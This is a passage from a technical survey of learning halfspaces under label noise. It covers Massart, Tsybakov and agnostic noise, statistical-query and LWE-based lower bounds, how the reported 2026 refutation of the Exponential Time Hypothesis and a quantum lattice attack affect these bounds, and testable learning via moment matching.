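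2. Inputs close to the origin can turn w the wrong way. An input's pull is proportional to its distance from the origin along the band, so theirs is weak, and it becomes negligible once the band is narrow compared with θ.
3. Noise multiplies the expected pull of each input by 1 − 2η(x). This factor is at least 1 − 2η, or 0.4 when η = 30%.

The gradient therefore cannot vanish while w is at a substantial angle to both the target and its opposite. The learner uses a narrower band to reach a smaller angle, and the noise there still never exceeds 30%.

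Step 3 fails for agnostic noise because the adversary can flip every label in a region, which makes the factor there −1, and those inputs then turn w the wrong way. As in localization, the adversary can concentrate its flips in a narrow band, so the learner has to stop narrowing the band earlier, and its error is a constant multiple of opt.

The bound on the sample size contains the factor 1/(1 − 2η)¹⁰, which is about 9,500 at η = 30% and 10 billion at η = 45%. When η may equal 1/2 and the threshold is arbitrary, *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* gives an algorithm with running time d^(O(log(1/ε))). This is more than polynomial, but the exponent grows more slowly than the 1/ε² for agnostic noise as ε shrinks. At ε = 1%, log(1/ε) is about 4.6 and 1/ε² is 10,000. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) studies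 arbitrary thresholds when the learner must also check its assumption about the inputs.

### Noise that approaches a coin toss

Tsybakov noise relaxes the Massart condition by letting flip probabilities come arbitrarily close to 1/2, as long as few inputs are that noisy. For parameters A > 0 and α between 0 and 1, the probability that η(x) ≥ 1/2 − t must be at most A·t^(α/(1−α)) for every t up to 1/2. With A = 1 and α = 1/2, at most 10% of inputs can have a flip probability of 40% or more, and at most 1% can have one of 49% or more.

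For well-behaved inputs, *Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* (2020) gave a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm for homogeneous halfspaces, and *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* gave a polynomial-time one later that year. For arbitrary inputs, Nasser and Tiegel show that efficient SQ algorithms cannot do noticeably better than 50% error. In their hard examples for Massart noise, only a tiny share of inputs is noisy, so η can be very close to 1/2 without violating the Tsybakov condition.

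### Restricting the noise or the inputs

Massart noise also requires that no classifier of any kind is more accurate than the target halfspace. If the true boundary is curved, the best halfspace is wrong more than half the time in some region, even when annotators make no mistakes. The data then violate the Massart condition for every η below 1/2, and only the agnostic guarantees apply.

The table compares the guarantees of efficient algorithms for homogeneous halfspaces, with η = 30%, opt = 2% and ε = 1%. The constant-factor entry assumes C = 5, since the theorems do not give a useful value.

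| Label noise | Arbitrary inputs | Well-behaved inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded at every point (Massart) | η + ε = 31% | opt + ε = 3%, in time polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Arbitrary (agnostic) | nothing better than 50%, unless opt is about (log d)/d or less | C·opt + ε = 11%, in time polynomial in d and 1/ε; for Gaussian inputs also opt + ε = 3%, in time d^(O(1/ε²)) |

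## What stays hard even with Gaussian inputs

With Gaussian inputs and arbitrary label noise, polynomial regression reaches error opt + ε in time d^(O(1/ε²)), while the known fully polynomial algorithms reach only a multiple of opt. No known algorithm reaches opt + ε in fully polynomial time, and there is strong evidence that none exists. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Optimality of Polynomial Regression for Agnostic Learning under Gaussian Marginals* that for SQ algorithms the exponent of d must grow like 1/ε², as it does for regression. If LWE is as hard as cryptographers believe, nearly the same bound holds for every algorithm.

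For any fixed ε, regression takes time polynomial in d, so these results concern how fast the exponent grows as ε shrinks.

### Labels that imitate noise

Suppose the inputs are Gaussian and the label depends only on z = v·x, where v is a unit vector that the learner does not know:

| z | below −1.18 | −1.18 to 0 | 0 to 1.18 | above 1.18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| label | + | − | + | − |

The halfspace sign(v·x) is correct whenever z is between −1.18 and 1.18, which covers 76% of inputs, so opt is 24%. Yet the labels are uncorrelated with every polynomial in x of degree 1 or 2. The means of y and y·z² are zero by symmetry. The mean of y·z is zero because, at the cut-off √(2·ln 2), the inputs outside cancel the more numerous inputs inside by being farther from the origin. The input's components perpendicular to v are independent of the label, so they add no correlation. The averaging rule's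 expected vector is therefore zero, as it would be if every label were a coin toss.

With more cuts, the labels can match coin tosses in more moments. Diakonikolas, Kane and Zarifis (2020), in *Near-Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLUs*, proved that k cuts are enough to make the mean of y·z^t zero for every t below k. They start with labels that alternate over very many narrow intervals, which makes all these means nearly zero. Because there are more cuts than means, they can slide the cuts along the line without changing any of the k means. They do this until two cuts meet or one goes to infinity, which reduces the number of cuts, and then repeat until only k are left.

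Some halfspace must also predict the labels better than chance. One of the k + 1 intervals has probability at least 1/(k+1), and the proof uses this to obtain a halfspace whose correlation with the labels (the mean of the label times the prediction) is at least 1/(2k). A correlation of 10% corresponds to 55% accuracy.

### Why averages cannot find the direction

In each query, an SQ algorithm chooses a function of x and y with values between −1 and 1, and receives that function's mean to within a tolerance τ. Goel, Gollakota and Klivans (2020), in *Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients*, point out that simulating such a query takes about 1/τ² examples.

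The inputs have the same Gaussian distribution for every v, so the algorithm can learn about v from a query only through the mean of y·r(x), for some function r. For coin-toss labels this mean is zero. If the mean is also below τ for the hidden direction, the algorithm may get the answer zero, which rules out only the directions for which the mean would have been larger than τ.

Each query excludes few directions because the labels for different directions are almost uncorrelated. If the first k moments vanish (those of degree 0 to k − 1), the correlation between the labels for u and the labels for v is at most |u·v|^k. In 10,000 dimensions, one can choose 100 billion directions whose pairwise inner products are all below 0.1. For the four-interval labels, k is 3, so the labels for any two of these directions have a correlation below 0.001. A single function r cannot have a correlation above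 0.1 with the labels for more than 111 of these directions, so excluding all of them with a tolerance of 0.1 would take about 900 million queries.

As k grows, queries must be accurate to within d^(−Ω(k)) to be useful, and there are exponentially many directions to exclude. If ε were less than half the correlation between the halfspace and the labels, a learner that reached opt + ε would predict the labels better than a coin toss, and so would distinguish hidden-direction labels from noise. The 2021 theorem states that, for ε no smaller than some fixed power of 1/d, an SQ algorithm that reaches opt + ε must either make 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries or ask for some average to within d^(−Ω(1/ε²)).

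### One quantity for both bounds

The exponent in this theorem comes from the same quantity as the running time of polynomial regression. Let E be the smallest mean absolute error that a degree-k polynomial can achieve when approximating a homogeneous halfspace. Regression with degree k guarantees an error of at most opt + E/2. For degree 1, E is 52%, which is also the correlation between sign(v·x) and the four-interval labels.

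The linear function that approximates sign(z) with the smallest mean absolute error is about 0.85z. It is below sign(z) for z between 0 and 1.18 and above it for larger z, and the pattern reverses for negative z. The four-interval labels are therefore the sign of the difference sign(z) − 0.85z. These labels are uncorrelated with every linear function. If one were correlated with them, adding a small multiple of it to 0.85z would reduce the mean absolute error, which 0.85z already minimizes. Since the labels are uncorrelated with 0.85z, their correlation with sign(z) equals their correlation with the difference, which is the mean absolute difference, E.

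The same argument works for every degree. The sign of the difference between a halfspace and its best approximation of degree k gives labels that match noise in every moment up to degree k and have correlation E with the halfspace. No labels that match noise in this way have a higher correlation. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove this by linear programming duality, and their theorem also covers other classes of functions that depend on a few directions.

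On these labels opt is (1 − E)/2, so regression's error guarantee of opt + E/2 is exactly 50%. For degree 19, E is 19%, so a halfspace can label about 60% of inputs correctly even though the labels are uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree up to 19. Since E shrinks like 1/√k as the degree k grows, labels whose correlation with a halfspace is of order ε can be uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree up to about 1/ε².

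The 2020 construction guarantees a correlation of only 1/(2k), so its bound on the running time was d^(Ω(1/ε)). For the four-interval labels, the guaranteed correlation is 17%, well below the true 52%. Goel and colleagues independently obtained the exponent 1/ε by starting from functions already known to be hard for SQ algorithms. For halfspaces, these functions are majority votes of several halfspaces. When the number m of halfspaces is odd, the majority wins by at least one vote, so some halfspace has a correlation of at least 1/m with the outcome. An agnostic learner with ε well below 1/m would therefore find a classifier that beats guessing, and boosting could combine many such classifiers into an accurate one.

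For richer classes, a gap remains between the upper and lower bounds on the degree. For an intersection of m halfspaces, the 2021 paper shows that the degree must be at least of order √(log m)/ε, up to logarithmic factors. The surface-area argument of Pesenti and colleagues shows that degree of order log m/ε² is enough, up to a logarithmic factor.

### Why a multiple of opt is still possible

All of these hard labels are very noisy. If the correlation is 10%, opt is 45%, and a guarantee of C·opt is no better than random guessing once C exceeds 1.11. The lower bounds therefore do not conflict with the fast constant-factor algorithms. Tiegel notes that opt is close to 1/2 in every known lower bound for Gaussian inputs, and that a lower bound for less noisy data would be very desirable.

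The known algorithms are faster on cleaner data. Daniely's scheme for homogeneous halfspaces reaches error (1+μ)opt + ε, and the exponent in its running time is of order 1/μ², up to logarithms. Choosing μ = ε/opt gives an error of opt + 2ε and an exponent of order (opt/ε)². With opt = 2% and ε = 1%, (opt/ε)² is 4, ignoring constants and logarithms, while 1/ε² is 10,000.

The SQ bound also limits how much anyone can improve Daniely's scheme. With μ = ε, the scheme guarantees error at most opt + 1.5ε, because opt is at most 1/2. If an SQ algorithm had the same guarantee but its exponent of d grew more slowly than 1/μ², it would reach opt + 1.5ε faster than the 2021 theorem allows.

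### From LWE samples to Gaussian inputs

An SQ bound does not cover algorithms that use examples for more than estimating averages. Until 2023, the only lower bound on running time for all algorithms was d^(Ω(log(1/ε))), which Klivans and Kothari had derived from the assumed hardness of learning parities from noisy labels. At ε = 1%, log(1/ε) is only 4.6. Their method could not give a stronger bound, because known algorithms solve their hard instances in about the time the bound requires.

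In February 2023, Tiegel and another group independently raised the exponent to nearly 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2023), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression*, start from ordinary LWE samples (a, b), where b is close to a·s modulo q. They refine a conversion by Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, which works roughly as follows:

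1. *Make the secret sparse.* Convert the samples into ones whose secret s has only m non-zero entries, each +1 or −1.
2. *Fill the gaps.* Divide a and b by q, so that all arithmetic is modulo 1, and add a little noise to the entries of a. They are then spread evenly between 0 and 1 instead of being multiples of 1/q.
3. *Unwrap.* Replace each entry of a with a draw from a wide Gaussian, conditioned on having the same fractional part. For example, 0.235 may become 2.235 or −1.765. The secret's entries are integers, so a·s changes only by an integer and b is still correct modulo 1.
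4. *Standardize.* Rescale the new vector to variance 1 and rotate it at random, which gives a standard Gaussian input x.
5. *Label.* Give x the label + if b is in the first half of its cycle and − otherwise.

As in the proof for arbitrary inputs, the labels are random if b was unrelated to a. Otherwise, they alternate between thin parallel layers of the input space. A learner that could predict the labels in the second case would distinguish it from the first, and so solve LWE.

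A halfspace with its boundary at the start of a positive layer is slightly more accurate than guessing. The Gaussian density falls with distance from the centre, so on the positive side each positive layer is slightly more probable than the negative layer just beyond it. If the pattern repeats every T standard deviations, the accuracy is about 0.5 + 0.1T. For T = 0.05 this is 50.5%, so ε must be below half a percentage point to guarantee that the learner does better than guessing.

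With thicker layers, the proof therefore shows hardness for larger ε, and a sparser secret gives thicker layers. Tiegel uses the standard form of continuous LWE, where T is of order 1/√d, so the result covers only ε of about that size. With a sparse secret, T is of order 1/√(m·log d), and m can be as small as any fixed positive power of log d. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore cover every ε from about 1/√(d·log d) up to just below 1/√(log d). Their lower bound on the running time has an exponent just below 1/(ε²·log d). For d = 1 million and ε = 1%, that exponent is about 700, ignoring constants, compared with 10,000 for regression.

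In their proof, the best halfspace may have a non-zero threshold. They take two parallel halfspaces that face in opposite directions and overlap in a narrow slab inside a positive layer. Outside the slab, exactly one of the two is right about each input, and inside it both nearly always are. Their accuracies add up to more than 100%, so at least one must beat guessing, but the argument does not show which. Huang and Juba proved the same bound for homogeneous halfspaces, whose boundaries pass through the origin, in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (April 2026). They write the alternating labels as a sum of sine waves and show that the slowest wave alone gives the homogeneous halfspace an advantage of order T. Requiring the boundary to pass through the origin therefore does not make opt + ε easier to reach, although it simplifies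 the constant-factor algorithms.

### Noisy parity on the cube

For inputs uniform on the cube, the evidence comes from the noisy parity problem. The label is the product of the coordinates in an unknown set S, and a constant fraction of the labels, say 10%, flip at random.

Kalai and colleagues use the fact that a parity is slightly correlated with a halfspace. Suppose S contains 101 coordinates. The majority vote of these coordinates is a halfspace, and it agrees with their product on 54% of the cube's points. After the flips, the majority vote agrees with 53.2% of the labels. An agnostic learner with ε = 1% would therefore find a classifier that is about 52% accurate.

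We can use such a learner to find S one coordinate at a time. To test coordinate i, we replace it with a fresh coin toss in every example and run the learner again. If i belongs to S, the labels become unpredictable and the accuracy drops to 50%. Otherwise, the problem is unchanged.

The correlation between the majority vote and the parity shrinks like 0.8/√|S|, so ε must be of order 1/√d for parities of up to d coordinates. According to Tiegel's summary, an agnostic learner with running time d^(O(1/ε^(2−β))), for some β > 0, would solve noisy parity in roughly 2^(O(d^(1−β/2))) time. The best algorithm known when Kalai and colleagues wrote their paper took about 2^(O(d/log d)) time.

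Like the hidden-direction labels, a parity is uncorrelated with low-degree polynomials, here those of degree below |S|. Its correlation with a halfspace also shrinks like 1/√|S|. Opt is again close to 1/2, where an error bound that is a small power of opt is useless, so the reduction does not conflict with the fully polynomial algorithm of Chandrasekaran and colleagues.

### Reliable learning

Some applications mainly need to avoid one kind of mistake. A spam filter, for example, should almost never discard a genuine message. In reliable learning, at most an ε fraction of all inputs may be false positives. The learner's false negative rate may be at most ε higher than that of the best halfspace with no false positives.

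*Reliable Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (Diakonikolas, Ren and Zarifis, 2024) showed that reliable learning takes much less computation than agnostic learning. Let α be the probability of the smaller side of the best reliable halfspace. For fixed α, the learner's running time is polynomial in d, with an exponent of order log(1/α), and somewhat more than polynomial in 1/ε. The exponent of d does not grow as ε shrinks, and at α = 10%, log(1/α) is about 2.3.

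The improvement comes from the negative labels. If the target has no false positives, every example with a negative label lies on the target's negative side. When the boundary passes through the centre, the mean of these examples must point away from the positive side, so the mean alone gives some information about the direction. When the positive side is small, the adversary can relabel part of the negative side as positive so that the remaining negative examples match the Gaussian's first few moments, but only up to a degree of order log(1/α). The learner uses moments up to about that degree to find a small set of promising directions, takes a random step among them, and repeats this in a thin strip around the new boundary. It has to restart many times because it can't check whether a step helped.

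For ε below α/2, the same paper proves an SQ lower bound of d^(Ω(log(1/α))), so the dependence on d is essentially the best possible. These results depend on how the problem is defined: the learner benefits only if some halfspace has no negative labels on its positive side. Huang and Juba study a variant in which every halfspace may have negative labels there, and the learner must find a homogeneous halfspace whose positive side has nearly the highest share of positive labels. Under the LWE assumption, they prove the same lower bound for this problem as for agnostic learning.

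### Running times and lower bounds

The table omits constants in the exponents. The second row is for homogeneous halfspaces.

| Inputs and guarantee | Best known running time | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, opt + ε | d^(1/ε²) | d^(1/ε²) for SQ algorithms; for all algorithms, an exponent just below 1/(ε²·log d) if LWE is hard and ε is below about 1/√(log d) |
| Gaussian, (1+μ)opt + ε | polynomial in 1/ε, times d^(log³(1/μ)/μ²) | for SQ algorithms, the exponent of d must grow like 1/μ² |
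| Gaussian, C·opt + ε for some constant C | polynomial in d and 1/ε | no superpolynomial bound, since the algorithm is already fast |
| Gaussian, reliable learning with smaller side α | d^(log(1/α)), times a factor independent of d that is more than polynomial in 1/ε | d^(log(1/α)) for SQ algorithms |
| Uniform on the cube, opt + ε | d^(log(1/ε)/ε²) | an exponent of about 1/ε² if noisy parity is hard |
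| Uniform on the cube, a small power of opt, plus ε | polynomial in d and 1/ε | no superpolynomial bound, since the algorithm is already fast |

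## How firmly the hardness results stand

Each of these lower bounds either assumes that some other problem is hard or covers only SQ algorithms, so none proves that a learning problem is hard for every algorithm. In October 2026, AI systems refuted one of the best-known hardness assumptions in computer science, and in November they found a quantum attack on a close relative of another such assumption. For halfspaces, these results undermine only a few bounds on proper learning.

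| Basis | Lower bounds that rest on it | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | proper learning, arbitrary inputs | a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem |
| Random XOR formulas are hard to refute | Daniely's bounds on improper learning, arbitrary inputs | an efficient refutation method that needs far fewer than n^(K/2) constraints at a constant noise rate |
| Plain LWE and unstructured lattice problems are hard | improper learning with agnostic or Massart noise, arbitrary inputs; opt + ε, Gaussian inputs | an algorithm with running time 2^(n^β) for some β below 1 |
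| Noisy parity is hard | opt + ε, inputs uniform on the cube | a much faster algorithm for noisy parity |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | some bounds on proper learning with a margin | a 3-SAT algorithm with running time 2^o(n), which now exists |
| No assumption, but SQ algorithms only | the exponent 1/ε² for Gaussian inputs and fixed ε; the exact barrier at η for Massart noise | nothing, but another kind of algorithm may be faster |

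If P = NP, a learner could find the halfspace with the fewest mistakes on any sample in polynomial time, and all the other assumptions in the table would also be false. The bounds on proper learners that assume only P ≠ NP are therefore the most secure.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining up to three true-or-false variables or their negations with "or". The problem is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, is the conjecture that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for this problem needs time 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables.

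On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) by running in time 2^O(n log log n/√log n), and Anthropic then released its own refutation. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the algorithm also works for longer clauses of any fixed length, which refutes the strong version of ETH too. A month later, Mazor and Pass posted an 18-page elementary proof, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

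The speed-up is slight at any practical size. Ignoring the constant and taking logarithms to base 2, the new exponent is 0.97n for a million variables. Even at n = 2^1000, the exponent is about a third of n, whereas n^0.99 would be about a thousandth of n. The algorithm therefore does not contradict assumptions that only rule out time 2^(n^β) for β below 1.

Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose returning to an older assumption of this kind. The Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt stated in 1990, is the assumption that no algorithm decides satisfiability for formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−c)), for any constant c > 0. Brunner and colleagues prove that SH is equivalent to the same statement about 3-SAT, with the number of variables n in place of L.

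Many ETH-based bounds still hold under SH with a slightly smaller exponent. Suppose a reduction turns a formula of size s into a problem of size N = s². An algorithm that solved the problem in time 2^(N^0.4) would solve 3-SAT in time 2^(s^0.8), which contradicts SH. For this reduction, ETH would rule out every running time of the form 2^o(√N), while SH rules out only those of the form 2^(N^(1/2−c)) for constant c > 0.

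### Learning results that used ETH

Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi proved one such result in 2019 for inputs in the unit ball and proper learners whose error is within a constant factor of the best error with margin γ. Under ETH, the running time of these learners must include a factor of 2^((1/γ)^(2−o(1))). If the reduction from 3-SAT has nearly linear size, as this exponent suggests, the randomized version of SH still rules out a factor of 2^((1/γ)^(2−c)) for every constant c > 0. The bound changes little because the original exponent already allowed for a small loss. One day after OpenAI's announcement, Manurangsi restated another ETH-based theorem, on finding dense subgraphs, under an equivalent of SH.

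*The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (2020) relies on a stronger assumption, Gap-ETH, under which exponential time is necessary even to tell satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment violates a constant fraction of the clauses. Gap-ETH is also false, because it implies ETH. But Brunner and colleagues show that, under SH, this task still can't be done in time 2^(m^(1−c)) for m clauses, so a proof that starts from Gap-ETH may still give a weaker bound.

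Other learning papers state their results under several assumptions, and only some of these have failed. In *Fast decision tree learning solves hard coding-theoretic problems* (2024), the weakest is W[1] ≠ FPT, which concerns finding k mutually connected vertices in a graph. It is weaker than ETH and remains open. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) has three versions of its main result:

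- If NP ≠ RP, which is P ≠ NP for randomized algorithms, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn a certain class from O(log n) examples. This stands.
- Under randomized ETH, no algorithm with running time 2^(δn) can learn such a class from δn examples, for some constant δ. This has lost its basis.
- A more general version assumes that some problem solvable in nondeterministic time p(n) needs randomized time 2^Ω(p(n)). This assumption fails too, at least on multitape Turing machines. Computational Complexity credits Subercaseaux with the observation that the 3-SAT algorithm speeds up the simulation of every nondeterministic computation.

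*ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026) appeared in July and lost its basis, ETH, within four months. It gives a quasipolynomial lower bound (one of a form like N^(log N)). Such bounds can survive in a weaker form under SH. For example, if a reduction produces a learning problem of size N = 2^√n, ETH rules out time N^o(log N), and SH rules out time N^((log N)^(1−c)).

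SH is too coarse to preserve logarithmic factors in an exponent. According to Brunner and colleagues' summary, Xiaoyu Li's October 2026 note on what the refutation means for learning theory proposes a finer-grained family of hypotheses, each ruling out randomized algorithms with running time 2^(L/(log L)^c) for one value of c. The new algorithms refute the hypotheses with c below 1/2 and leave the rest open.

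### How much hardness the LWE proofs assume

The lattice-based bounds don't use ETH, but many of them assume that LWE takes nearly exponential time. Translating LWE directly into 3-SAT and running the new algorithm does not undermine these bounds, because the translation needs too many variables. The secret consists of n numbers, each modulo a polynomial in n, so it takes about n·log n bits. With at least one variable per bit, the algorithm's time bound exceeds 2^n.

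A faster algorithm for LWE could weaken these hardness results, depending on the exact assumption they use. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) compares the assumptions in several learning papers, including Klivans and Sherstov's early work on intersections of halfspaces.

| Result | Running time that the assumption rules out |
|---|---|
| Klivans and Sherstov, intersections of halfspaces, 2009 | polynomial |
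| Halfspaces with Massart noise, 2022 | 2^(n^β) for every β below 1 |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, opt + ε with Gaussian inputs, 2023 | 2^(n^β) for every β below 1 |
| Tiegel, agnostic noise, 2023 | 2^(n^β) for every β below 1 |
| Vardi, weaker assumption | 2^O(n^β) for one β between 1/2 and 1 |
| Vardi, stronger assumption, and Tiegel's 2024 paper on intersections of halfspaces | 2^o(n) |

An LWE algorithm with running time 2^(n/log log n) would contradict only the assumptions that rule out 2^o(n) time. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (Gao, Han and Hu, 2026) already gives such an algorithm for an easier variant, in which the secret's entries and the errors are at most a power of log n. The algorithm recovers the secret in time 2^((1/2+o(1))n/ln ln n), and the result covers the unstructured family behind the encryption scheme FrodoKEM. Vardi's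 paper and the work on Massart noise use far larger errors, of order √n.

If the 2^o(n) assumption failed, a weaker assumption would still give weaker versions of Vardi's theorems, which concern juntas, functions of N variables that depend on only a few of them. Under the 2^o(n) assumption, learning is hard once the number of relevant variables grows faster than log log N · log log log N. Under the weaker assumption with β = 2/3, that number must be at least of order √log N · (log log N)² for the hardness result to apply.

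Tiegel's bound for arbitrary inputs would also weaken gradually if faster attacks on continuous LWE were found, because the degree of the lifted polynomial only has to be much larger than √n. If the fastest algorithm for continuous LWE took time 2^(n^0.9), the same construction would still rule out efficient learners when opt is about exp(−(log d)^0.88). The construction would fail completely only if continuous LWE could be solved in about 2^√n time or less.

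### The quantum attack on structured lattices

Tiegel's proof shows that a fast learner would yield a fast quantum algorithm for worst-case lattice problems. If such an algorithm were found another way, the proof would no longer be evidence against fast learners, although one could still assume that LWE is hard for classical computers.

The attack Anthropic found in November 2026 applies to structured lattices. In Module-LWE, each entry of the secret is a polynomial instead of a number. The rank is the number of entries, and the degree is the number of coefficients in each. Rank 1 gives Ring-LWE, and degree 1 gives plain LWE (*Beyond LWE*, 2026). For a fixed rank and growing degree n, the attack takes quantum time n^O(log n), according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), Aaronson concludes that Ring-LWE and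 Module-LWE no longer count as hard for quantum computers.

The speed-up does not carry over to plain LWE, because the exponent grows polynomially with the rank, and in plain LWE the rank is the whole dimension. CIRG, a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better classical attack on mainstream lattice cryptosystems, structured or unstructured. It adds that other findings in the same work strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. The learning proofs use only plain LWE and unstructured lattices.

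*A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) is another quantum result, and it comes closer to plain LWE. It solves a problem of recovering a secret from copies of a quantum state, and suitable forms of that problem are equivalent to LWE. However, the algorithm needs quasipolynomially many copies, and the known reduction from LWE supplies only polynomially many. The result could lead to an attack on LWE if the algorithm needed fewer copies or the reduction supplied more.

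### Random XOR formulas

Daniely assumes that no efficient algorithm can refute random XOR formulas, that is, certify that no assignment satisfies nearly all of their constraints. In *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem*, Bangachev (2026) surveys attacks on the easier task of distinguishing random formulas from ones with a randomly planted solution.

These attacks look for a set of constraints in which every unknown appears an even number of times, so that the unknowns cancel. The simplest case is two constraints on the same K unknowns. If 1% of the constraints are wrong, their required signs agree 98% of the time, compared with 50% in a random formula. By the birthday paradox, two constraints on the same K unknowns are likely to exist once there are about n^(K/2) constraints.

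Gaussian elimination finds a cancelling set among any n + 1 constraints, but the set may be large, and each extra constraint adds noise. For a set of 1,000 constraints, the product of the required signs has a mean of 0.98^1000, or about two in a billion, which is too small to detect.

Bangachev improves on a method that combines short cancelling sets with Gaussian elimination. At noise rate n^(−δ), for δ between 0 and 1, the new algorithm needs slightly more than n^(δ+(K−1)(1−δ)) constraints. This is fewer than n^(K/2) only when δ is above 1/2, meaning a noise rate below 1/√n. Daniely's formulas have a constant noise rate, for which the birthday method remains the best algorithm in the survey.

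There is also evidence that refutation is hard. *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's* (2014) makes a similar assumption about random K-SAT formulas and cites a proof that a broad family of convex relaxations cannot refute formulas with n^(K/2−ε) constraints. This evidence is not conclusive, though. Bangachev notes that a recent refutation algorithm for noisy parity does better than one would expect from the known lower bounds for the same family of methods.

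### What SQ bounds leave out

An SQ lower bound is a theorem, so no new algorithm can refute it, but it doesn't cover algorithms that use individual examples, which may be much faster. Noise-free parity is the standard example. Suppose the label is the product of an unknown subset of 100 coordinates on the cube. The products of two different subsets are uncorrelated, so a query with tolerance 0.001 can rule out at most a million of the 2^100 possible subsets. An SQ algorithm may therefore need about 10^24 queries. Gaussian elimination finds the subset from little more than 100 examples, in about a million steps.

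Gaussian elimination also contradicts hardness predictions based on low-degree polynomials. According to Bangachev, these predict that noisy XOR with fewer than n^(K/2) constraints is hard at every noise rate, but algorithms that use Gaussian elimination solve it when the noise is low enough.

Lattice basis reduction, which finds short vectors in a lattice, can recover a hidden direction that SQ algorithms cannot find. In continuous LWE without errors, each label is z = γ(w·y) + k for an unknown integer k. The vectors y from n + 1 samples are linearly dependent, so some combination of them with real coefficients is zero, and the same combination of the labels equals that combination of the unknown integers. If the numbers are precise enough, basis reduction finds the integers, and linear algebra then gives w. This method takes polynomial time and tolerates exponentially small errors, but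 it does not work at the much larger errors used in the LWE-based proofs.

Some of the lower bounds for halfspaces are still proved only for SQ algorithms. Ignoring constants, the LWE-based bound of Diakonikolas and colleagues for Gaussian inputs applies at ε = 10% only while log d is below 100, so only the SQ bound covers higher dimensions. The exact barrier at η for Massart noise also applies only to SQ algorithms, as do the lower bounds for reliable learning and for Tsybakov noise on arbitrary inputs.

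## Checking the assumption on the data

Guarantees for Gaussian or log-concave inputs are void if the inputs follow some other distribution. Nothing in the learner's output reveals the failure, and held-out data often can't either. *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022) describes a learner with a guaranteed error of at most opt + 1%, where opt is the lowest error of any halfspace. Suppose its classifier has 25% error on fresh examples. Opt may be 24%, in which case the guarantee holds, or some halfspace may be nearly perfect and the learner missed it because the inputs weren't Gaussian. Held-out error is enough only when it is small. If it is 2%, the classifier is within two percentage points of the best halfspace whatever the input distribution.

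Testing directly whether the inputs are Gaussian is impossible. Suppose someone draws 10¹⁶ points from a Gaussian, stores them, and then generates data by picking stored points at random. The resulting distribution is discrete, so it is as far from Gaussian as a distribution can be. But a sample of a million points contains a repeat with probability only about 0.005%, and without repeats it looks exactly like a Gaussian sample. The same construction works for any larger sample if the list is made long enough. Uniformity on the cube can be tested in principle, but the number of examples needed grows like 2^(d/2), which is about 10¹⁵ for d = 100.

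### Soundness and completeness

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's way out was to test for less. In testable learning, an algorithm receives labelled examples from an unknown distribution and either rejects them or outputs a classifier. It has to meet two requirements, each with high probability:

- *Soundness.* If it outputs a classifier, the error is at most opt + ε, whatever the distribution of the inputs.
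- *Completeness.* If the inputs really are Gaussian (or follow whichever target distribution the algorithm is for), it does not reject.

It is hard to meet both requirements at once, though an algorithm that always rejects is sound and an ordinary learner that never rejects is complete. The soundness requirement can be relaxed by replacing opt + ε with a weaker guarantee such as C·opt + ε.

The algorithm can meet both requirements without recognizing a Gaussian. It should accept the list of 10¹⁶ stored points, because every halfspace contains nearly the same fraction of these points as of the Gaussian's probability. A learner for halfspaces therefore works equally well on both.

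### Comparing moments

The main procedure puts a test in front of polynomial regression:

1. Compute the sample mean of every monomial up to degree k.
2. Compare it with the Gaussian value. For example, x₁⁴ has mean 3, x₁²x₂² has mean 1, and any monomial with an odd power in it has mean 0.
3. Reject if any difference exceeds a set tolerance.
4. Otherwise, fit a polynomial of degree k to the labels of the same sample, as in ordinary polynomial regression.

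Rubinfeld and Vasilyan first check that very few inputs have an extremely large coordinate and discard those inputs, because an unknown distribution could have infinite moments.

Checking only low-degree moments is not enough. Suppose each coordinate is independently −√3 with probability 1/6, 0 with probability 2/3 and √3 with probability 1/6. All moments up to degree 5 then match those of the Gaussian, yet two thirds of the inputs lie exactly on the hyperplane x₁ = 0. The moments first differ at degree 6, where the moment of x₁ is 9 instead of 15.

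For a homogeneous halfspace, one can calculate how far its probability can stray from the Gaussian's 50% when all moments up to a given degree match exactly:

| Matching degree | Possible probability of the positive side |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0% to 100% |
| 4 | 17% to 83% |
| 8 | 23% to 77% |
| 40 | 36% to 64% |
| 200 | 44% to 56% |

The range shrinks like one over the square root of the degree, so a range of width ε takes a degree of order 1/ε².

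### Why matching moments suffice

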